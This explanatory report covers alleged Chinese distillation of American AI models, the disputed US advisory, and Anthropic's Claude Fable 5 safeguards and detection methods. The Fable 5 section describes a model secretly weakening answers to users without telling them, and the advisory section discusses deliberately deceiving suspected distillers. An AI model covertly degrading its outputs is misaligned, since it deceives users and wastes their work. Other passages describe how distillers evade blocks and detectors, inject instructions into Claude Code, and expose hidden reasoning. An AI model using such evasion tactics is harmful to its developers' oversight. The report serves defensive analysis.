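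He didn't explain how the government knew. Anthropic's records could show requests moving from one route to another, but they wouldn't show a platform inside Moonshot, so he may have relied on intelligence or an insider. The claim about the servers weakens the case that distillation explains K3, since better chips would help too.

Moonshot probably had less than three months with Fable before it launched K3. In late April, ASIS reported that Anthropic was still sharing Mythos, its most restricted model, with only 40 organisations, and on 22 July Johnson called Fable "recently-released". TheZvi's *On Kimi K3* gives early 2026 as the reported cutoff for K3's training data. If that is right, Fable's answers came too late for most of the base model's training.

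They could still have contributed to fine-tuning. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. If a software repair takes 50 exchanges, Moonshot could have recorded 200,000 repairs in 40 days. At 25,000 tokens per repair, that makes 5 billion tokens. K3 uses about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so training on the whole collection once would take

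$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{9}) = 1.5 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. At the speed DeepSeek reached when it trained V3, 512 H800 chips would finish in under three hours. Moonshot didn't send all of those exchanges to Fable, and some of them came after K3's launch, but the calculation leaves plenty of room. The accusation is possible as far as the last stages of training go. It can't explain the base model.

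Other public evidence is thin. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that users saw an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes call itself Claude in January. That has the same weakness as V3 calling itself ChatGPT, and it happened before Fable was available. TheZvi reports that some testers found K3 oddly weak at cybersecurity for a model that programs so well. One suggested distillation from Fable as a possible cause, because Fable refuses many cybersecurity requests and its answers would have given K3 few examples to learn from. But the same tester had seen this weakness in every open-weight model and thought poorer reasoning was the more likely cause.

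Moonshot didn't answer Johnson's request for comment. It denied the accusation within days and attributed K3 to its own innovations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also advised American developers to alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

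The agencies list the American models that each company used and the skills it wanted. For DeepSeek, they name 12 models and nine skills but give no count of exchanges, no sample prompts and no matching passages from its training data. Some of the skill names, such as "functional creation optimization" and "API rule-driven tasks", read like labels from somebody's internal files. The agencies may have seen such files, but they don't say where the list came from.

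Some of the listed conduct isn't unauthorized distillation. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, and that it inserted instructions meant to make the tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. The software development is ordinary use, though by a company that Anthropic won't sell to. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence from OpenAI lets anyone train on its answers.

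The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek never presented that figure as its full cost.

### Dates that don't fit

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled the 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the 12 didn't exist when DeepSeek released R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates* dates DeepSeek's V4 to 24 April 2026, and a British government test that TheZvi quotes puts Sonnet 4.5 seven months before V4, which is consistent with the September date.

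DeepSeek later released several updated versions under the names R1 and V3. The table shows which of the 12 models had come out by the time of each version:

| DeepSeek version | Released | Listed models that had become available since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| V3 and R1 | December 2024, January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4, "GPT-4 Nano" |
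| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI has never sold models called GPT-4 Mini or GPT-4 Nano. The agencies probably mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025.

No version of R1 could have been trained on outputs from GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5, because the last version, R1-0528, came out before both. V3.1 could have been trained on GPT-5 outputs, though it came out only two weeks after GPT-5. The first model that could realistically have used Sonnet 4.5 outputs is the final V3.2, since DeepSeek released an experimental V3.2 on the same day that Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. V3.1 and V3.2 both came out after mid-2025, so the sentence in the advisory is wrong as written. It could be roughly right if the agencies meant the whole V3 family and a campaign that continued until the end of 2025.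 They may also have merged the records of several projects into one list.

The mistake matters a lot for the original R1, the model that made distillation a political issue. At least nine of the 12 listed models came out after R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but neither produces long reasoning traces. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, though, and Anthropic's July 2026 figures are a separate allegation about a later period.

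The skills on the list are mostly legal work, question answering and several kinds of writing, and they don't include mathematics either. That fits R1's published scores, which fine-tuning improved mainly outside mathematics.

MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The agencies say it distilled Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, a month before Google released Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro for M2.1, an updated version released in December. The dates in the StepFun and Z.AI entries have no such conflict. Every model listed for StepFun had been released by December 2025, within the period the agencies give. The agencies say Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens by mid-2026 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April.

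### Beijing's replies and the talks in Chengdu

China first responded the day after the April memorandum, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the claims groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*).

The reply to the K3 accusation on 27 July contained more of an argument. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson for the Chinese ministry objected that the United States had ignored how soon Chinese models follow American ones and how good some of them are. This seems to imply that a copier would need longer. It is a poor defence against an accusation of fine-tuning, since a few weeks of collecting answers and a few hours of training could be enough. The spokesperson's better objection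 was that Washington had offered no evidence.

The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but didn't name any. In a related case that O'Brien mentions, Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on an open model from Moonshot. But Anysphere started from weights that Moonshot had published for others to use, so it didn't have to deceive Moonshot to get them.

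After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that the agencies provided no evidence, but doesn't mention the impossible dates.

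Chinese officials had apparently been more flexible in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned them that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Reuters revealed the exchange in November, in a report that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting against conduct that was theft. It made no concrete commitments. The Chinese regulator didn't comment, so this account of its position comes only from the American side.

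### What Chinese documents show

The same Reuters report contains the best evidence that doesn't come from the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that researchers used American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, that companies built software to automate the process, and that specialist workers prepared the results for training.

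One of the papers comes from Alibaba, a company on the US agencies' list. In April 2025 its researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. This public account of distillation by the company's own staff is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's denial. The work also differs greatly from the covert campaigns that the agencies allege. It involved small models, and the paper does not cover how Alibaba trained its largest ones.

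Universities have published similar work. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model on those plans. Reuters also cites the Shanghai group's 2024 experiment with OpenAI's o1 models, whose researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work.

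An earlier Reuters review, published in August, covered more than 80 papers and patents linked to the Chinese military and drew partly on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In one paper, members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model, to write examples for a system that monitors social media.

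Other papers in that review are weaker evidence. One describes shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone, which is distillation in the ordinary sense, but Reuters doesn't report that the teacher model was American. The two American models Reuters names in the military work, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, were well behind the frontier by 2026.

Published papers probably understate the practice, because a company won't publish what it wants to hide. The documents support the narrower conclusion that training on American models' answers is common in China and that many people there see no reason to conceal it. They fit the agencies' claim of government "awareness" better than they fit government direction. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but Reuters found no instruction to distill American models.

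### How much distillation explains

The agencies write that distillation is the core of the six companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is not safe, because a model's answers are cheap compared with chips, and a company might collect huge quantities of them for a modest benefit. TheZvi thinks Moonshot would distill Claude even if it helped only a little.

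A US official similarly told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters reports no measurement from either side. Just Security, which favours sanctions, had conceded after the April memorandum that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one company. The agencies' lists of models and skills don't show this either.

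Kratsios's claim that copies fall short is compatible with the agencies' position, since a company could rely mainly on distillation and still produce a weaker model. His claim does suggest that a student model that has mostly learned what benchmarks measure should disappoint on harder and less familiar work. TheZvi expected this of K3, but only to a modest degree.

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank known as SCSP, published a report on the subject. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, its online companion, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude by four Chinese companies. These are Anthropic's own figures from February and June, so they don't independently confirm the scale. SCSP's comparison of model performance is more useful. It uses Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, and reads these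 approximate values off a chart:

| | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 points |
| January 2025 | 3 points |
| November 2025 | 9 points |

A later comparison, which isn't on the chart, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158.

The gap tripled during 2025, the year the agencies say Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax joined DeepSeek in distilling American models. If distillation were the main driver of Chinese progress, one would expect the gap to have narrowed. This evidence is only suggestive, because training takes time to show results and the gap might have grown even more without distillation. SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't prove distillation caused it, and that benchmarks can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

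K3's own score is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to TheZvi, a preliminary result put it exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. A large boost from Fable should have lifted it above that line. But if earlier Chinese models had also learned from American ones, the trend already includes some of the benefit, and K3's place on it is only weak evidence that K3 got no such boost.

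Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom TheZvi quotes, tried to separate the stages of training. He judged K3's base model to be about halfway in quality between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in May and November 2025. The midpoint of those dates is nearly 11 months before K3's release. Allowing for K3's other advantages, he put it about eight months behind. The difference of about three months seems to come from something outside the base model's training. Distillation is an obvious candidate, but so is Moonshot's own reinforcement learning. TheZvi concludes that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story".

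K3's design accounts for part of the rest. Moonshot says that a new architecture, with improved training methods and data, let K3 turn computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The architecture can't have come from Claude's answers, because they don't show how Anthropic builds its networks. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the computing power needed by a factor of several, roughly the same as the gain Moonshot reports. The two figures may overlap, because Moonshot's improved data could include answers from Claude.

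## Claude Fable 5 and defences that make answers less useful for training

A developer that can't keep distillers off its service can still try to make its answers less useful to them. Anthropic included a safeguard against distillation in Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026, five weeks before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. A day after the release, it apologised for another of the model's safeguards, which secretly weakened some answers. Several reports confused that safeguard with the one against distillation.

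### Which answers Anthropic weakened

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The main difference is that Fable 5 runs with additional classifiers, programs that screen requests for restricted subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes both models, lists these subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that would accelerate frontier AI development.

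At launch, when a classifier detected one of the subjects other than frontier development, the service passed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Requests about frontier development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train very large models, stayed with Fable 5, which gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic originally wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*), but replaced that wording on 11 June.

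Anthropic said it could weaken an answer by changing the prompt before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal calculations during generation, or adding a small set of extra weights. It expected to do this to about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The hidden safeguard therefore applied to work on frontier models, while suspected distillation triggered a visible one from the start. Axios' launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), also describes Fable 5 handing distillation requests to Opus 4.8. WinBuzzer later wrote that Anthropic had secretly altered answers to suspected distillers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes quiet rerouting to a lesser model, which the original card had ruled out for the hidden safeguard.

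The mistake is easy to make because the same company might send both kinds of request. It might ask for worked solutions to 10,000 mathematics problems, which looks like distillation. It might also ask why a training run keeps crashing on 5,000 chips, which is frontier development even if the company never trains a model on the answer.

### The objections and the apology

Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". An engineer who gets a bad suggestion from Fable 5 would normally assume the model had made a mistake. Under the hidden policy, the engineer couldn't tell whether the suggestion was a mistake or deliberate, and might waste days of work and a lot of computing time on it.

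Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while promising to hinder anyone else who tried to do the same. Anthropic's stated reason was that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that the company was particularly worried about Chinese rivals.

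Anthropic's change addressed only the secrecy. Since then, its apps have sent flagged requests to the latest Opus model and notified the user. The API blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the developer has opted into a fallback model. Howard's objection still applies, though *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors and that its serious mistake was hiding the refusal.

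In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company also said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find out what triggers it. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible might mean more false alarms for honest users while it improved the classifiers.

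Visible safeguards let outsiders measure their effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 had secretly weakened its own answers, the testers would have seen only a lower score.

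### Should developers deceive suspected distillers?

Three months later, in September, a US government advisory recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to "high-confidence" malicious distillation requests without telling the user, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026).

The best argument for altering answers instead of refusing requests is that a refusal helps the distiller. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies' software automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks it. An altered answer gives that software no signal to switch, so the distiller keeps paying for bad data and may train on it. Even rare alterations could force a distiller to check everything it collects.

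However, the agencies report that these companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Ordinary customers usually don't run such checks, so a well-organised distiller may find and discard the altered answers while a student or a hospital's programmer believes them.

How often honest users would get altered answers depends on the classifier. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 come from distillers. If the classifier catches 90% of the distillers' requests and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, the developer will alter 9,000 answers to distillers and 9,990 to honest users. A stricter classifier might catch only half of the distillers' requests and wrongly flag one in 100,000 of the rest, so the developer would alter 5,000 answers to distillers and about 100 to honest users. The agencies' limit to high-confidence cases would therefore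 greatly reduce the number of altered answers to honest users, but it would also let more distillation through.

Resellers make the problem worse because their customers share accounts. If a developer altered every answer to a reseller's account because one customer was distilling, the other customers would get bad answers too. Giving them faulty code would be unsafe even if they had broken the developer's terms by using a reseller.

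Whether altering a response is justified also depends on the kind of alteration. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) cites a leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that Anthropic silently added descriptions of fake tools to some sessions, presumably to spoil the records for anyone training on them. Adding fake tools is much easier to justify than giving wrong answers, provided that real customers still get correct results. Secretly giving wrong answers is hard to justify without near certainty about who is asking, and the Fable 5 episode suggests that customers would not forgive many mistakes.

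### Hidden and encrypted reasoning

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by openly withholding the most useful material from everyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with raw reasoning traces. Many developers have also restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of copying, according to Libon and colleagues.

This protection is partial, since the Shanghai group that distilled o1-mini in 2024 had no access to the model's raw reasoning either. It also disadvantages honest customers, who pay for the reasoning but can't look through it to find the error when Claude gives a wrong answer.

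If Anthropic withheld the reasoning completely, it would be missing from the conversation that a customer's software sends back with each request, and Claude would have to continue a long task without its previous working. Anthropic therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block" that the customer can store and send back but can't read.

Encryption was not enough, because distillers could manipulate conversations to expose the reasoning inside the blocks. In response, Anthropic introduced a rule it calls preserved thinking. When a thinking block comes back, the API checks that the messages, instructions and tools before it are the same as when Claude produced it. If they have changed, the API returns an error. The rule began with accounts created on or after 31 August 2026:

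| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Not covered |

It also applies to customers who reach these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. It has since restricted thinking blocks on Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 so that only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for a distiller that loses an account to continue with the same records on another.

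Honest developers also change earlier parts of a conversation. An agent that works for hours can fill the model's context window, so its software often replaces older messages with a summary. Other programs insert reminders or add tools halfway through a task. The new rule can break all of these programs. Anthropic offers features for summarising conversations and changing tools, but both are in beta, and developers have to adapt their software to use them.

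A developer can instead let the API discard the affected reasoning and continue. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes. Repeating 20,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $1 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens, so a company whose agents did this thousands of times a day would spend thousands of dollars a day. Leaving conversations unchanged can also save money, because the API can reuse work it has already done on them. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

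Preserved thinking is a more precise measure than secretly spoiling answers, and developers know when it affects them. But it protects only the reasoning, so a distiller can still collect finished code, have Claude grade a student model's attempts, or ask it to write new tasks. Anthropic has not published figures on how much distillation the rule has prevented or how many honest customers it has inconvenienced.

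### Antidistillation sampling

Researchers have also tried to make the visible text itself less useful for training. In 2025 Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, in which a model still follows its own probabilities when picking each token but also favours tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

Let $q(y)$ be the teacher's usual probability for the next token $y$. Let $\Delta(y)$ be an estimate of how much a student's loss on a test would rise after a small training step on that token. The teacher then picks from the adjusted probabilities

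$$\tilde{q}(y) = \frac{q(y)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(y)}}{\sum_{v} q(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}}$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$, nothing changes. The developer doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it estimates $\Delta$ with a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student.

Suppose the model is about to write the next word of a solution and has three options (the numbers are invented):

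| Next word | Usual probability | $\lambda\Delta$ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.70 | 0 | 0.44 |
| thus | 0.28 | 1 | 0.47 |
| however | 0.02 | 2 | 0.09 |

"Thus" is now slightly more likely than "so", which does the reader little harm. "However" has become more than four times as likely as it was, and choosing it could make the solution wrong. Over hundreds of tokens, such choices can ruin an answer, so the defence also makes the teacher's own answers worse.

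Libon and colleagues tested the defence on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. They report that it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%. This is a much better trade-off than making the teacher's choices more random, but few paying customers would accept a model that solves about 70 problems out of 100 when it used to solve 90.

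### Rewriting the reasoning

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma and colleagues avoid this loss by letting the teacher finish its answer normally. A second model then rewrites the reasoning to make it less useful for training, but must keep the final answer correct and the text coherent.

The researchers used an automatic search to find good instructions for the rewriter. One model proposed an instruction, and the rewriter applied it to a set of reasoning traces. The researchers then fine-tuned small stand-in students on the rewritten traces and measured how much less accurate they were than students trained on the originals. The proposing model used these scores to propose another instruction. Calculating changes to the text mathematically worked less well and took a lot of computation.

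With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Training on rewritten traces instead of the originals reduced the students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH.

The teacher's gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter about 120 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes. Anthropic does not have a much stronger model to correct its best one. A frontier developer could at most hope to keep accuracy unchanged, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every answer. Customers would also wait longer, because the rewriter needs the complete trace before it can start.

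Accuracy also doesn't fully measure what customers lose. Many people read a model's reasoning to learn how to solve a problem or to check the answer. Reasoning that trains a student model badly might also teach people badly, even if the final answer is correct. This would matter less for a programming agent that only has to deliver working code.

Ma and colleagues found that more capable students suffered more, which is encouraging for the defence. However, their largest student in these tests had 3 billion parameters, and Chinese developers train models hundreds of times larger. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning on the teacher's text. Rewriting a trace does nothing to stop a distiller from using the teacher to grade its own model's attempts. (The researchers used the same technique to put watermarks in the text, which serve to detect copying afterwards.)

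### How to judge such defences

A defence can look strong because it was tested against a weak distiller. Libon and colleagues argue that every claim about a defence should state how many requests the distiller can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and see. The claim should assume no limit on what the distiller does with the answers on its own computers, because the developer can't prevent it.

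The original test of antidistillation sampling allowed one request for each of 5,231 prompts, and the distiller trained on every response it received. Libon and colleagues repeated the test with a more capable distiller and a larger budget. At the defence's weaker settings, the student's loss of accuracy shrank from about 40% to a few percent.

A larger budget is a realistic assumption. Even at the highest estimate of what Moonshot paid for the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, doubling their number would have been cheap compared with training a frontier model. Libon and colleagues count prompts and requests separately because getting more good prompts is harder than sending more requests.

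They also suggest a minimum budget for any fair test. A defence that makes answers less reliable forces honest customers to ask again, so the distiller should get at least as many attempts as they need. If each attempt at a problem succeeds 70% of the time, an honest customer needs on average

$$\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 1.43$$

attempts. For 5,231 prompts, that comes to about 7,500 requests instead of 5,231. The more a defence damages the answers, the larger the budget it has to withstand.

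Libon and colleagues say researchers have tested several defences too narrowly, including trace rewriting. This is slightly unfair, since Ma and colleagues tried two more sophisticated methods of training on rewritten traces, and both produced a worse student model than ordinary fine-tuning. But their tests of these methods didn't give the distiller more requests or change what the API allowed. Libon and colleagues consider a defence that creates false confidence worse than none, and they want developers to repeat their tests whenever they change their API, since one new feature can make a defence useless.

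Their experiments tested one defence, with small models and easy mathematics, so they provide little evidence of how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's measures work against a company with thousands of chips. To learn that, outsiders have to rely on what people at Anthropic and OpenAI tell reporters.

### Did safeguards delay GLM-5.5?

The most direct evidence comes from a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). According to the report, Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but two people familiar with the matter said it was behind schedule. One of them attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

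The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same month. Since 19 November, data centres outside the country have needed a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Z.AI had still hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the same source said the rule could delay the model until 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* also describes the two pressures together.

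The new rule probably didn't cause the original delay, because it took effect only 11 days before the end of November, though Z.AI may have had to change its plans in anticipation. Another possible cause is the model's size. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November, and a company attempting such an increase can easily fall behind whatever Anthropic does. Z.AI has also begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek had lost time on V4 by trying to train it on Huawei's chips.

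The source also did not identify the safeguards responsible. Anthropic says that Z.AI used Claude mostly to clean up data it already had. This cleanup requires only ordinary answers, so encrypting Claude's reasoning would not have prevented it. If safeguards did slow Z.AI, better detection of its accounts may have mattered more than any change to the answers.

Moonshot's reaction is somewhat better evidence that safeguards have an effect. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Those companies' latest releases had also become attractive substitutes, so Moonshot might have added them anyway. Moonshot, Google and Meta didn't immediately respond to Reuters. If the account is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own models harder to copy, but Moonshot has moved some of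 its copying to their competitors' models.

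## Detecting distillation in API traffic and in finished models

A developer can search its API traffic for accounts that are collecting answers for distillation, which means finding a few distillers among a great many honest customers. After a rival releases a model, the developer can also test it for traces of answers from the developer's own model. This involves only a handful of suspects, but the developer may have to convince a court of the result.

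### Volume, repetition and coordination

The simplest signal is volume. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba came through about 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. The accounts also all used one fixed prompt, which let Anthropic link them. The signals were much weaker in another campaign, which passed on nearly 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

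Accounts that look ordinary individually can share payment details or a schedule, as Anthropic says DeepSeek's did. If a distiller hides these links well enough, the developer must rely on the text of the questions alone.

### Comparing batches of questions

A single question from a distiller usually looks normal, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test batches of 1,500. A small language model first turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares the incoming batch with past questions from ordinary customers. Its measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

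$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

where $k$ is the similarity of two questions, $x$ stands for past questions, $y$ for incoming ones, and the bars are averages over pairs. Suppose ordinary questions have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. If the incoming batch is ordinary too, all three averages are about 0.30 and the result is about 0. If the incoming questions are nearly all about algebra, they might have a similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.28 to the past ones, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.56 = 0.24.

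To set the alarm threshold, Liu and colleagues compared ordinary batches with each other and took the value that only 5% of those comparisons exceeded. The developer therefore needs no examples of distillation to start with. They tried the detector on 14 pairs of ordinary and distilling traffic:

| Share of the batch from a distiller | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
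| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The best competing method at the 5% level caught 70.5% of batches, but it also flagged 14.2% of the ordinary ones. Detection depends heavily on batch size. In tests on five of the pairs, the detector caught a 5% share in only 1.2% of batches of 100 questions. The detector also depends on clean records of past traffic. When distillers' questions made up 5% of those records, it flagged 62.7% of ordinary batches.

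Detecting distillation in these tests was easier than it would be on a real API. Much of the "ordinary" traffic came from research datasets such as film reviews and news articles, while the distillers' questions were about medicine or drawn from Wikipedia text. A company that sells a coding model has to distinguish programmers from distillers who also send programming problems.

Khilar tested a detector of the same type on about a million real chatbot messages. The threshold was meant to produce a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Real customers are less uniform than a dataset and often act together. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. A distillation campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than every group of honest customers that week.

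Khilar's detectors look for groups of accounts whose questions shift in the same direction. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design them, they caught 86% to 100% of simple campaigns, with false alarms in about 2% of cases. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. The best detector still caught about half of the campaigns that mixed in ordinary questions.

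However, the distilling accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in those tests. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms rare, and distillers would make up a far smaller share of accounts on a large API. The detectors also can't tell why a group's questions have shifted. When a few accounts ran a standard mathematics benchmark, a normal way to evaluate a model, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks. If distillers forward real customers' requests, their traffic may match honest traffic so closely that no test of the text alone can separate them.

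Evading detection may reduce how much a distiller gains. Khilar trained a student model on the answers each campaign would have collected, and the campaigns that escaped every detector gave it at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. However, the student had only 360 million parameters, and a distiller with its own customers could use their questions instead of inventing convincing ones.

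### Most flagged accounts may be honest

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when distillers are rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is distilling, and a detector catches 95% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. Among 100,000 accounts:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 100 | 95 |
| Honest customers | 99,900 | 999 |
| **Total** | **100,000** | **1,094** |

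Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged accounts, about 9%, belong to distillers, so banning them all would cut off more than ten honest customers for each distiller. Liu and colleagues report 100% detection and 0.3% false alarms for undiluted traffic. Even at those rates, only about 25% of flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

False positives accumulate with repeated testing. If a developer ran a test with a 1% false-positive rate every week and the errors were independent, about 41% of honest customers would trigger it at least once in a year. Heavy users with repetitive work would be most at risk, and they are often the highest-paying customers.

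An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate an account, not to ban it. If the developer ran a second check with the same error rates on the 1,094 accounts, about 90 distillers and 10 honest customers would fail both. This assumes the two checks' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. A company evaluating models might send near-identical questions from several accounts and pay for those accounts with one card, failing both a text check and a payment check for the same innocent reason.

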